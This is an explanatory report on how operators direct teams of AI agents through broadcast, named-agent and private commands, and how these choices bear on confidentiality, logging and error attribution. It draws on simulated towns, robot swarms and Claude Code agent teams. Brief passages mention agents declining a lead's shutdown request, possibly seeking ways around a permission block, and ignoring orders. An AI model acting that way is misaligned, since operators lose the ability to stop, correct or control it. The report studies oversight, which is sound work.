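# How people give commands to teams of AI agents: broadcast, named and private channels, and who answers for errors

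## Agent teams and the three ways to command them

An agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) that acts by using tools in repeated steps. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and chooses the next call, repeating this until it finishes or someone stops it. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a post by engineers at Anthropic, defines an agent more briefly as a model using tools in a loop. An agent team is several agents working on a shared task and exchanging messages. The person who directs and supervises the team is its operator.

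Most teams are small. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) let one agent decide how many others to start on a programming task, and it started four or five on average. By contrast, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. The company's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's staff gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that call for a proof and gave others the versions that call for a disproof.

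In experiments by Samway and colleagues, where agents had to rebuild a program from a runnable copy and its documentation, teams outscored single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and credited much of the gain in quality to the extra tokens.

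### Why most teams have a lead

In most teams, a lead agent divides the task, directs the other agents and reports to the operator; some systems call it the orchestrator or coordinator. *InconLens* (2026), a study of how to diagnose inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, counts this centralized design among the most widely used in practice. According to the study, the design suits supervision because the lead assigns the subtasks, follows their progress and decides whether to continue or stop, so its messages give a compact summary of the whole job's progress.

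The alternative is for every agent to talk to every other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines a decentralized team this way, with a link between each pair of agents and a consensus at the end. A team of nine then has 72 one-way links, compared with 16 if eight agents talk only with a lead. Agents may not talk across the team even when they can. When Samway and colleagues gave every agent a tool for messaging any other running agent, 84% of the messages went to the lead and 4% passed between workers. They caution that nothing in their set-up rewarded workers for talking to each other, and that the lead could still keep track of everything in these tasks.

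Some hierarchy also develops without being designed. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run a small company of agents, with a "CEO" and up to eight specialists who share one reward. The design specified the CEO but not a layer of leads below it. In software-building tasks, the share of specialists hired into lead roles rose from about 1% to 11% during training.

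A lead agent can still give bad instructions. Early versions of Anthropic's research system let the lead give short orders such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that each agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) lists consistency, oversight and clear points of intervention as benefits of central control, and a single point of failure as one of its drawbacks. An operator who speaks only to the lead depends on it to pass the order on correctly.

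### What an agent knows

The lead has to pass orders on because each agent has its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, even when all the agents run on the same model. Zarov and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as π(a | θ, c), where the next action a depends on the model's weights θ, which are identical for every agent in their company, and on the context c, which differs. An instruction that never enters an agent's context has no direct effect on what that agent does.

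By default, an agent sees very little of what the rest of its team knows. In experiments by Samway and colleagues, each worker saw its own subtask but not the full task or the other workers' conversations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a message between agents carries only its text, not the sender's history or files. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) says that, for an agent, information does not exist unless someone has written it down and made it accessible. It advises people to work in channels that the whole organisation can read and to keep private messages for sensitive matters.

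An agent can also lose text it has already read from its context. The agents of Zarov and colleagues have a context window of 131,072 tokens. When an agent's history reaches 114,688 tokens, the software replaces the older part with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens and keeps only the recent part word for word. The full text remains available, but the agent has to look it up. An order given early in a long job may therefore be shortened to half a line in the summary or left out entirely.

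Economists have long studied this difficulty as the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates to another, the agent, who knows or does things the principal cannot observe. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the idea to AI teams, with the lead as principal and the workers as its agents; a human operator can also be the principal. They distinguish hidden information, which the agent has before the delegation, from hidden action, which comes after it, and call the gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets agency loss. Watching everything is a poor remedy, because a person who needs longer to check the work than to do it gains nothing by delegating, and a lead cannot fit the full contexts of all its workers into its own context window. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*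 (2026) adds that each side lacks information the other has, and that monitoring reduces the loss without eliminating it. Rauba and colleagues worry mostly about agents with goals of their own, and their evidence for that concern comes from experiments in simulated settings. But even a perfectly obedient agent can break a rule that never reached it.

### Describing a command

Five properties describe a command well enough to compare systems. The sender is whoever gives the command, usually the operator and sometimes the lead. The addressees are the agents the sender wants to act on it. The audience is everyone, agent or human, who can see it when it is sent. Its force is whether it is a request, which an agent may misread, forget or decline, or an enforced control, which the software carries out whatever the agent decides. The record is the log of who gave which command to whom, when, and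 with what result.

Engineers already label messages in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template with fields for the sender, the receiver (one agent's name, or the word "broadcast"), the type of message, the content and the time. Because the template has only one field for the receiver, it can't show that an order is for one agent but that the others are meant to overhear it. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents schedule meetings while guarding private information, comes closer to treating the audience as a separate choice. Its experiments run the same game with private messages, with a chat for the participants of one meeting, and with a chat that every agent can read.

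Shutdowns show most clearly how commands differ in force. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that an agent can reject the lead agent's request to shut down, but the operator can stop it with a keypress.

A message sent privately to one agent can still be readable by others later. In the company built by Zarov and colleagues, a direct message goes to only one agent, but every agent can open any teammate's complete history and find the message there.

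### Three channels

Write T for the set of agents in a team, D for the addressees of a command and A for the agents in its audience. The operator, who has just typed the command, sees it in any case. Three combinations deserve names:

- a broadcast command, where D = A = T: every agent should act on it, and every agent sees it;
- a named-agent command, where D = {i} and A = T: agent i should act on it, and the whole team sees it;
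- a private command, where D = A = {i}: agent i should act on it, and no other agent sees it.

If every addressee must see the command, a team of n agents has 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ possible pairs of D and A, or 19 for a team of three. The three channels cover seven of these: one broadcast, three named-agent commands and three private ones. The other 12 are orders to part of the team, or orders that part of the team overhears, as in the meeting chats of *CalBench*.

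This scheme is the report's own, made for comparing cases, and the field has no standard equivalent. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, survey how people and agents communicate and sort the systems by structure (centralized, decentralized, hierarchical) and by mode (conversation, observation, a shared pool of messages). Under their categories, an order the whole team can see and an order hidden from the rest of the team can be classed together. Many products, including Claude Code, treat a message to a named agent as private, so addressing an agent by name does not by itself make a command visible to the others.

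Sending a post to many agents does not guarantee that they all read it, either. In Zarov and colleagues' company, each agent chooses how closely to follow each channel. On the full setting, the agent receives posts word for word. On the light setting, it gets a snippet and a pointer, and on mute it gets nothing unless the post mentions it by name. So although every agent can look the post up, only some have it in context.

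### One rule, three ways

A team of three agents, T = {lead, coder, tester}, maintains a shop's website, and all three can write to its database. Auditors will soon copy the table of customer records, and the operator wants the table left alone until then. The shop has not yet announced the audit. The operator can tell the whole team not to alter the table before the audit, tell the coder in front of the others, or tell the coder in private. An hour later, the lead orders the tester to add a column for phone numbers to the table, and the tester adds it.

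The table below assumes that nobody has passed the rule on, that every agent that saw it still has it in context, and that the agents cannot read each other's histories.

| Channel | Who knows the rule | Who can break it unknowingly | Who could leak it | What an investigator can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Lead, coder, tester | Nobody | Any of the three | The lead gave an order against a rule it had, and the tester had the rule too |
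| Named-agent, to the coder | All three, though it names only the coder | Lead and tester, if they think it binds the coder alone | Any of the three | Both saw the rule; whether they thought it covered them stays open |
| Private, to the coder | Coder | Lead and tester | Coder | With the private log: neither agent knew. Without it: an ordinary order and no sign of a rule |

Fault is hardest to assign when the operator addresses a command to one named agent in the shared channel. Every agent has read it, but the lead can still reasonably conclude that only the coder is barred from the customer table and give the job to the tester. If the operator meant the rule for everyone, the mistake is the operator's for addressing it to one agent. The operator is also at fault when the command is private, having told one agent and left two others able to do the damage. But an investigator can establish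 this only if the private log survives and the investigator is allowed to read it.

Suppose the lead gives the job to the coder instead. Under a broadcast, the coder can cite the rule, but under a private command it has two conflicting orders and can't explain its refusal without telling the lead about the audit. If it refuses without explaining, the lead may well give the job to the tester.

All three versions of the rule are requests. The operator could also remove the team's permission to write to the table, which would keep the column from appearing regardless of which agents knew why. But an agent that finds the table blocked and doesn't know the reason may waste an hour on it or look for a way around the block. This is reasoning from the definitions, not an experimental result, and real models also break rules they have clearly been given.

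Four questions carry over from the shop to real systems. The first is who can see the command, including which of the operator's human colleagues. The second is whether the command can stay confidential, which depends as much on the record and on what the addressees later disclose as on the initial audience. The third is error attribution, or whether an investigator can find which person or agent caused a failure, and at which step. For this, the log must show who received a command as well as who was supposed to obey it. In the company that Zarov and colleagues describe, the sender of a post gets a receipt that counts how many teammates received it in full, in preview or not at all, but the system does not log the agents' channel settings, so an investigator could learn that somebody had missed a rule but not who. The fourth is whether the intervention works. A request has to reach the agent's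 context before the agent acts, and the agent then has to follow it. An enforced control has to cover every agent that could do the harm.

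## Questions and interventions in a simulated town

Researchers can study whether a command works more easily in a simulated town than in an office, because the software records each agent's location and activity at every step. Each agent plays a resident with a job, a history and acquaintances, and researchers use these towns mostly to study social behaviour. The design goes back to *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park, Morris and colleagues put 25 agents in a village called Smallville and gave users several ways to intervene.

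A user could question a resident in a chosen role, such as news reporter. To give an order, the user spoke as the resident's "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the words as a directive. The user could also change a resident's surroundings. When the user set Isabella's stove to "burning", Isabella turned it off and remade her breakfast. Inner-voice commands were private, but residents could tell others about what followed from them. After a user told John through his inner voice to run against Sam in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

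*GOD* (Luo and Guan, 2026), short for Govern, Observe, and Direct, gathers controls like these into one system, which its *Overview* calls an operator console for an agent society. Luo and Guan, who work at Huawei, connected an existing simulator, AgentSociety, to JiuwenClaw, a program that runs the agents, and added a browser page as the interface to both. On that page, the operator watches the residents on a map, pauses the run or moves it forward a step, and types two kinds of commands, ASK and INTERVENE.

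### Asking without changing the town

ASK sends a question to one agent, a group or the whole town. When the question is for a single agent, the software sends it with the current simulated time and requests a first-person answer based on the agent's profile, its current situation, recent questions and the state of the session. A question to the whole town goes through the simulator's router. Neither kind of question changes the environment.

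This means that ASK doesn't change the town, but it may affect later answers. Agents also draw on recent questions when they answer, so an operator who asks a resident about a public event could influence what that resident says an hour later.

### Three routes into the next step

INTERVENE changes what can happen in the next step. At the start of a step, each resident receives an observation that covers its location, who is nearby, recent messages, what it can do there and the latest public event. The prompt adds the resident's profile, some shared background, a list of skills and any pending instruction from the operator. The resident then picks one skill, such as walking somewhere, messaging a neighbour or posting to the group. When all the residents have finished, the software records their locations, actions, emotions and messages in a frame of the replay. A command can enter this loop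 in three places, depending on how the software classifies the operator's sentence.

If the operator tells all the residents to gather at the library, the software treats this as a movement order and calls the map's pathfinder, which works out a walkable route. The model doesn't first have to process the order in the agent's prompt, so the order is close to an enforced control, but only over where the agent goes.

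If the operator announces that a nearby volcano has erupted, the announcement goes to the event publisher, which can change the current phase of the simulation, add the eruption to what residents observe in later steps, and post it to the group mailbox. This is a broadcast command in a loose sense, because every resident gets the news but chooses its own response. Each observation includes only the latest public event, so a second announcement may replace the first, which then remains only in messages and memory.

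Other instructions to chosen residents take the third route. The software holds the text and inserts it only into those residents' next prompts. The rest of the team cannot see the instruction, whether it is a private command to one resident or an order to several. Recipients can still pass it on by message. GOD has no separate route for a named-agent command, so an operator who wanted to give one would have to publish an event with the resident's name in it.

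*YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar choice in a simulator for up to 100,000 agents. A user can broadcast a message to all of them at any time, or talk with a single agent to interview it or guide it towards a behaviour. The user can also rewrite an agent's profile mid-run. This is more drastic than an order, because it changes the character the agent plays and the agent cannot refuse it. The paper's experiments test the quality, reliability and speed of the simulations, but not whether agents follow a broadcast.

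### The record beside the replay

GOD stores every question and intervention in one format with five fields: the target, the prompt, the result, the simulated time and the step. The live page and the replay both show each record next to its step. If residents crowd into the library, an operator can look up the order that preceded it without matching separate logs by hand.

The record of a command has no field for its sender or its audience. Leaving out the sender does no harm while one person runs the town, but it would matter once two people shared the console. A reader has to infer the audience from the route the command took. The record is enough to see what followed a command, but showing that the command caused it takes more evidence. The same problem comes up with the X-ray beamline in a later section.

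A GOD replay in the browser includes the operator's command log, and the hosted replays need no login. If the operator publishes a replay, any visitor can therefore read an instruction that only six residents saw during the run.

Keeping commands apart from events helps an investigator see what the operator caused. *AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) instead gets stalled simulations moving with "nudges" that its software writes straight into the simulation's database of events. A nudge might move a professor into the classroom or have the professor remind the students about homework. The students treat it as something that happened in the world and decide for themselves how to react. Unless the software marked the nudges or listed them elsewhere, an investigator reading the database would see the professor speak but could not tell that the operator was behind it.

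### What the tests measured

Luo and Guan scored 15 completed runs on a map of the Peking University campus. Every run used the same 22 residents, starting positions and model, Qwen-Plus. One run had no event. The other 14 came from ten scenarios, four of which they ran twice. The scenarios included volcano and earthquake warnings, a power cut, a diplomatic visit and a false rumour of a cancellation.

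Each of the 14 runs followed the same sequence. The operator first asked five residents (a student, a teaching assistant, a librarian, a reporter and a coordinator) where they were and whether they knew of a public event. The operator then injected the event, advanced the simulation two steps and questioned the five again. After that, the operator gave a movement order, advanced one more step and asked three of the residents targeted by the order why they were where they were.

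| Check | Result | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Destination recorded | 78 of 84 targeted agents | After one step, the saved state lists the commanded place as the agent's current or target location |
| Event trace | 212 of 308 agent-runs | A distinctive word from the scenario appears in the agent's replay data within two steps, or in its interview answer without a denial |
| Answer matches saved state | 169 of 182 answers | The answer contains a name for the saved location or part of the saved action |
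| Event absent before it happens | 70 of 70 answers | The answer denies the event or leaves out its distinctive words |
| Event present afterwards | 74 of 112 answers | The answer contains such a word without a denial |

The movement figure is high partly because an agent passes the check once it has been given a destination, even if it has not arrived. All six misses came from a single run, in which the pathfinder reported the gymnasium as unreachable. They are faults of the map or the pathfinder, so they are not evidence about whether agents obey.

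Luo and Guan add the last two rows together and report 144 of 182, although the two results are very different. The agents never mentioned an event too early, but they left it out of a third of their answers afterwards.

The check on the "why" question is also weak because it gives credit to a resident that cites the event, such as the volcano, as its reason for being somewhere. The operator's movement order had just sent the resident there, and the pathfinder had arranged the walk. Matching the saved state shows that an agent can report where it is, but the command record is better evidence of why it went there than the agent's own account.

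### A misread syllable

In the first round of tests, the software sent some announcements down the wrong route. It recognised movement orders by trigger words, including *dao*, Chinese for "to" or "arrive". The same syllable occurs in *shou-dao* ("receive") and *dao-fang* ("visit"), so the software could treat a sentence about receiving a notice or about a diplomatic visit as a movement order. Luo and Guan fixed the parser, added a test for the fault and reran the six affected runs from scratch. After that, all 14 event commands took the right route.

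They call this 14 of 14 result a regression check, meaning a rerun of the cases that had exposed the fault to confirm that the repair worked. It does not estimate how well the parser would handle new sentences. The first round is better evidence of that, since six of its runs failed on wording that nobody had yet tuned the parser to handle.

An operator can easily mistake this kind of fault for disobedience, because the prompt field of the record contains the announcement they typed, yet the residents carry on as if nothing had happened. The operator has to check the route to see that the residents never received it.

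*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets users check how a language model has interpreted their request before it takes effect. The system simulates the evacuation of 12,278 people from an outdoor university graduation. The model turns a typed or spoken request, such as one for another coordinator near the south side, into structured commands, each made of an action and its data. The user previews the commands and applies, edits or skips them. The software then checks details such as names and coordinates, passes each command to the handler for that type of action and saves a record. The model can still misread a request, but the user has a chance to notice if it has turned an announcement into a different command.

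### The notice that left no trace

In one of GOD's scenarios, news of the diplomatic visit went only to staff. Six of the 22 residents received it as a targeted instruction, and the response to the command recorded it as accepted for all six. Over the next two steps, none of the scenario's distinctive words appeared in any resident's replay data or interview answers.

A command is delivered when its text enters the addressee's context, accepted when the software or the agent acknowledges it, and has an effect when it changes what the addressee does in the way the sender wanted. The record shows only that the staff notice was accepted, and apparently only by the software, because GOD first stores a targeted instruction and inserts it in the prompt at the next step. Delivery is likely if the software then worked as designed, but whether the notice had an effect is unknown.

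The silence may have an ordinary explanation. The six agents may have read the notice and carried on with their day, prepared for the visit in words that the check did not look for, or needed a third step. They may also have kept quiet because a notice for staff is not something to chat about. The result is good if the operator wanted the visit kept confidential, since there is no sign that any of the six told the other 16, but it is a warning if the operator wanted preparations to begin.

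The scoring also distorts the share of agent-runs with a trace. Luo and Guan count all 22 residents in that run as possible carriers, including the 16 who were not sent the notice. Excluding the run raises the share from 69% to 74%.

The staff-only run is also the closest GOD's tests come to comparing channels, because other runs announced the same visit to everybody. But it is a single run, and the main results pool the public announcements with all the other events. The method could support a proper comparison. Luo and Guan ran four scenarios twice, and in three of them the residents ended up distributed over the map in exactly the same way both times. A difference between channels might therefore be easy to see, although four pairs are too few to rely on.

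Smallville had already shown that agents can hear about an event without acting on it. Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 12 other agents knew about it. The researchers confirmed this by finding the conversation in which each had heard the news, which is stronger evidence that the news reached them than a matching word would be. Five of the 12 came. Three of the others cited conflicts, and four expressed interest when asked but had made no plan to attend. The agents ran on a model from the early days of ChatGPT, so the proportions are only of historical interest.

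The system of Li and colleagues rebuilds every active agent's prompt for each new announcement, so delivery is almost certain. Even so, when one user made an announcement, agents ignored it and kept heading for an exit near a fire. Coordinators, the simulated staff who direct people nearby, have less influence by design. Li and colleagues set the chance that an agent reacts to one at 50%, as an assumption about real crowds. In an evacuation model, planners want to see some people ignore instructions. The same behaviour would be a fault in agents that maintain a database, so compliance rates from simulated towns do not apply to working teams.

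Agents may also respond to an order some time after they receive it. In case studies by Ma and colleagues, 12 of 17 automatic nudges put a simulation back on course and five had no effect. All five were repeats that the software sent before the agents had responded to the previous nudge. An operator who sees no reaction after a step or two may likewise repeat an order that was about to work.

Luo and Guan did not test GOD with operators, and their 308 agent-runs reuse the same 22 profiles on one model, so they are far from 308 independent trials. Li and colleagues did observe users, but only five, all emergency planners from one university team. Questioning the agents helped explain why the simulated crowd formed orderly groups during a shooting. One planner interviewed them and learned that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. But the planners gave orders far more often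 than they asked for explanations. Their individual sessions contain 259 interventions, 32 inspections of single agents and three interviews. One planner admitted to sometimes forgetting that inspection was possible because there were so many features.

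## One operator and a team of robots

The closest thing to a direct comparison between commands for chosen agents and commands for an area comes from robot research. That research is dated, because the robots had no language models and only switched to whatever behaviour the operator set. *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis, 2012) reports the experiment, which had 32 participants, most of them students at the University of Pittsburgh. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) analyses the same experiment more fully.

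### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Each participant directed a simulated swarm with one of two methods. With selection control, the operator drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them one of seven behaviours, such as stopping, spreading out or heading for a point. Those robots kept the behaviour wherever they went. With beacon control, the operator put a marker on the map, and every robot within its range adopted the marker's behaviour, including robots that arrived later.

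The task was to gather information from people who appeared at random places on the map. Robots collected the information when they were close enough, and it decayed if no robot was nearby. The score was the amount of information that reached the base station in five minutes. After 25 minutes of training, each participant played seven missions on five maps, which ranged from an open field to cluttered rooms. The table gives averages per mission with 100 robots.

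| Measure | Selection | Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions from the operator | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour among the robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacon operators caused more than twice as many changes of behaviour as selection operators but scored lower. Beacon operators whose beacons affected more robots tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.45). Kolling and colleagues note that a mistaken beacon lasts longer than a mistaken selection, since it keeps redirecting robots until somebody removes it. A simple program that let the robots wander and approach any information they sensed scored 847, more than either group. But on the maps with obstacles, selection scored highest at 719, compared with 695 for the program and 590 for beacons.

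The experiment also varied the size of the swarm from 50 to 200 robots, with weaker robots in larger swarms so that the swarm's total capability stayed about the same. The program's score did not change significantly. The human operators' scores fell by about 0.8 points for each added robot with selection and 1.5 with beacons. Scores with beacons were slightly higher than with selection at 50 robots and lower at 200.

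The 2013 paper concludes from this that selection scales better, but its joint analysis of all the swarm sizes found no significant interaction between method and number of robots. The gap at 100 robots is firmer evidence than the difference in slopes. In 2012, Kolling and colleagues had suspected that beacons scale better, because in the largest swarms selection operators who gave more instructions scored much higher, while beacon operators gained little from being busier. A well-trained person might therefore run a huge swarm with a few good beacons. The only participants with that training were two people who had helped to build the system. They scored higher with selection in six of seven missions, but a sample of two is weak evidence.

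In the terms used for the shop, selection picks the addressees by identity, and a beacon picks them by place rather than broadcasting to the whole team. No robot overheard an order meant for another, so the experiment bears on how hard it is to direct the right robots, not on confidentiality. Both kinds of command were enforced controls, so the lost points came from the operators' choices, not from robots misreading or declining orders.

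### How many robots one person can serve

Sycara and Lewis describe the operator's effort in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* using the notation computer scientists use for algorithms. Setting a route for each of n independent robots takes effort proportional to n, written O(n). Marking a search area on a map takes one action, or O(1), for any number of robots, provided they can divide the area among themselves. Effort grows faster than n when the robots depend on each other. For example, if two robots are pushing a box, correcting one soon makes it necessary to correct the other.

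For robots that need attention one at a time, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a formula in 2004 for the number that one person can serve:

FO = AT / IT

Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots one operator can keep busy. Activity time (AT) is how long a robot works usefully after a command, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with one robot. If a robot works for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 10, the operator can keep six robots busy before the first needs attention again.

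Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having groups of eight people race each other for prizes, each using up to 18 simulated robots to find targets in a maze. Robots that stopped at the first obstacle had an average activity time of 4.36, and about 1.5 of them were active at once. Robots that planned a way round obstacles had an average activity time of 14.42, and about 5.1 were active at once. The researchers could not measure interaction time directly because most of it is spent thinking, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, the number of robots active at once. The result was close to 3 for both kinds of robot, which fits the formula because the controls were identical.

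The formula overestimates fan-out if interaction time is held fixed. Before giving an order, the operator has to check which robot needs help, recall what it was doing and work out what to do next. Olsen and Wood expected the first two steps to take longer with more robots. Suppose checking adds one second per robot to the 10 seconds in the example. Four robots then need 4 × 14 = 56 seconds of attention per minute. Five would need 5 × 15 = 75 seconds, which is more than a minute, so the fan-out drops from six to four.

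Operators who don't trust their robots to work alone can manage even fewer of them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can, and reports that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. In one example, an operator who returns to every robot after 30 seconds can serve only two, although each robot could have worked alone for 60. *FleetScape* (2026) reports that researchers still use the fan-out ratio to estimate how many drones one person can control.

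### A language model in every robot

Language models can raise activity time because they let a robot solve more problems without help. They also let the operator type orders in ordinary sentences. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, the Human-in-the-loop Multi-Robot Collaboration Framework (*HMCF*). Each robot has its own agent, and an assistant agent leads them.

The operator describes the task. The assistant reads the description and a profile of each robot, which includes details such as its battery level and whether it can climb stairs, and then assigns the subtasks. Each robot's agent checks whether its robot can do the job and asks for a different allocation if not. If a robot meets an obstacle or runs low on power while working, it alerts the assistant, which collects a status report from every robot and reassigns the work. The robots check their new tasks before they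 continue.

A person can step in through any of the three channels: the group chat for a broadcast, the same chat with @ and a robot's name for a named-agent command, and a one-to-one chat for a private one. Li, Wu and colleagues found that long conversations led the models into errors, so each robot's agent processes only the messages tagged with its name. The other robots may therefore never process a named-agent command, though the operator can follow everything in the group chat and the assistant takes named orders into account when it next allocates work. The assistant doesn't see private orders, so it may give the robot a conflicting task, which would put the robot in the same position as the coder in the shop.

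The tests covered 50 simulated household and workplace tasks, each run ten times, but did not compare the channels. The full system succeeded in 92.4% of runs and took 15 steps on average. Without the person, it succeeded in 88.2% and took 17 steps. When the researchers also removed the robots' own checks, success fell to 76.6% and the average rose to 24 steps. Human involvement therefore added 4.2 percentage points (the reported 4.76% gain is relative), and the robots' checks added 11.6.

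The supervisor in these tests had an unusually easy job. The system asked for help only when a robot's agent and the assistant disagreed, and the supervisor, a robotics expert who knew the simulator, answered each request with a single yes or no and was always right. Real supervisors will miss some errors, which the two Microsoft studies discussed later examine. Li, Wu and colleagues also had two wheeled rovers and a robot dog search a laboratory for apples. The assistant gave the larger rover an area that the smaller one could not reach, and the robots asked the supervisor for help because none of them could pick up an apple. The researchers demonstrated only this one task and reported no success rate.

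Other systems involve the operator earlier or later than HMCF does. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems across this range. At one end, the robots' language models discuss a plan, and no robot moves until a person approves it. At the other, a robot works alone until it gets stuck, then posts a request that any person or robot may answer.

When robots request help as they need it, the operator can monitor them less closely while things go well, but several robots can get stuck at once. Sycara and Lewis describe simulated rescue missions in which operators did better when robots reported that they needed help. Operators did less well when they saw the requests one at a time, in order of arrival, than when they saw the whole list.

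None of the systems in the survey had been tested for how the operator's mental load changes as the team grows. Li, An and colleagues consider such tests essential for knowing whether one person can oversee more than a handful of robots. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) has since studied this for robot swarms. Other recent experiments measured workload while varying something else. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale with an interface built around a shepherding robot, compared with 11.87 for teleoperation. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) tested 18 volunteers in three scenarios of rising difficulty. The volunteers felt more pressure when a sequence of subtasks failed and they had to return to the language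 model. If that holds generally, an operator's workload may depend as much on the number of failures as on the number of robots.

### Orders that pass through a commander

Speaking only to a lead agent saves the operator effort, but the orders then depend on the lead's connections to the team. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) tested how much a team's performance drops when those connections are poor. Four simulated defenders guarded an area against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. A language model chose tasks for each side, and there was no human operator.

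The researchers compared three ways to organise the defenders. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned everyone's tasks. In the consensus team, each defender bid for tasks and an auction procedure outside the models assigned them. The independent team used the same bids without the auction. Each team played 300 episodes under five network conditions. The first column of results below pools the four conditions without falsified reports, and the other two show the change from a perfect network, with 95% confidence intervals.

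| Team | Episodes with a breach | Short radio range | Falsified reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 32% | +18 points (+1 to +36) | +12 points (−4 to +27) |
| Consensus | 15% | −2 points (−13 to +10) | +5 points (−6 to +16) |
| Independent | 29% | +12 points (−3 to +26) | +3 points (−14 to +21) |

The radio result is the stronger of the two. Only 61% of the commander's orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, whereas in the consensus team, a defender that lost contact could still act on its own bid. For falsified reports, the commander's interval includes zero, so the rise could be chance. The rise also depends on the model, as intruders got through in 22 of 60 episodes with falsified reports when the commander was the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but in only four when it was GPT-6.1 Sol. Ullah and colleagues report that comparison only for falsified reports and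 a perfect network, so it doesn't show whether a better model copes with lost orders.

Poor orders also explain part of the commander team's record. The inexpensive commander told a defender to scout in only 16 of 39,077 assignments, and intruders went unseen 59% of the time, compared with 41% of the time when they faced the consensus team.

The radio result is a reason for an operator who commands through one lead to give every agent the standing rules in advance, so that an agent out of contact still has them. It also suggests having agents confirm to the operator that they received an order, because the lead may not detect that it failed to arrive. But agents that share one computer rarely lose messages this way. Their lead is more likely to omit or reword part of an order, which this experiment did not test.

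The results also do not favour bypassing the lead. The independent defenders did about as badly as the commander team. On a perfect network, at least two of them were committed to the same task in 68% of checks, while the consensus team had no such duplicates. An operator who gives orders directly to each agent has to prevent these clashes, which takes interaction time.

### Orders in plain language

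The main objection to commanding robots in ordinary language is that orders can be ambiguous. "Search the rooms near the entrance" does not specify which robots should go, which rooms count or when the search is over, whereas a beacon set to "stop" has only one meaning. Li, An and colleagues describe a test that provides some evidence for this objection. Five agents had to form a circle with a set spacing, and one agent's model interpreted this as an instruction to move to the centre.

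Precise languages also take effort to use. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator gained nothing. In the fan-out formula, activity time and interaction time would rise together. A fixed set of commands is quicker to use, but it covers only the situations its designers foresaw.

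Many systems therefore have the language model translate the operator's sentence into a formal plan and leave the rest to conventional software. Ambiguity in the sentence can then cause errors in the translation. Li, An and colleagues warn that if the translation is plausible but wrong, the software will correctly solve the wrong problem. HMCF's checks would not catch this because they only test whether a robot can do a task. They would stop a rover from accepting an order to climb stairs, but would still let it go to a room the operator didn't mean.

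The operator has to see how the system interpreted an order before the robots act on it, as users of the evacuation simulator could. Naming the robot also helps, because the system then has to interpret only what to do, not who should do it. A broadcast is riskier because each robot's model interprets the sentence separately, and the interpretations may differ. With these precautions, plain language is a reasonable choice for orders the operator has time to check, but an emergency stop should remain a button because there is no time to check it.

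## Messaging single agents in a coding team

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the operator of an agent team gives orders in plain language and can press keys to stop or interrupt an agent. Agent teams are an experimental feature that users have to switch on. Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 describes the controls in detail but includes no tests of how well people or agents use them.

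### The lead, the teammates and their files

The operator opens a session, which is one running conversation with Claude, and describes the job. That session is the lead until it ends. It can start other sessions, called teammates, and Anthropic suggests three to five for most jobs. Each new teammate loads the project's standing files, including CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for every session on the project. It also receives a prompt from the lead but not the lead's conversation, so it gets the operator's own request only if the lead copies it into the prompt.

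The lead can add a lot of detail to a short request. In an example from alexop.dev's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a developer asked in two short sentences for a team to check a blog. The lead wrote five tasks and started five teammates. One task listed more than a dozen pages to fetch and the parts of each page to look for, none of which the developer had mentioned. If one of those details had been wrong, the lead would have introduced the mistake.

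A team can also form without the operator asking for one. While the feature is on, any helper agent that Claude names starts as a teammate, and Anthropic notes that the software shows no confirmation prompt.

Teammates share a list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign tasks, but a teammate that finishes early can also claim the next free one. This weakens private commands, because the shop's tester could claim the job of adding a column without being assigned it.

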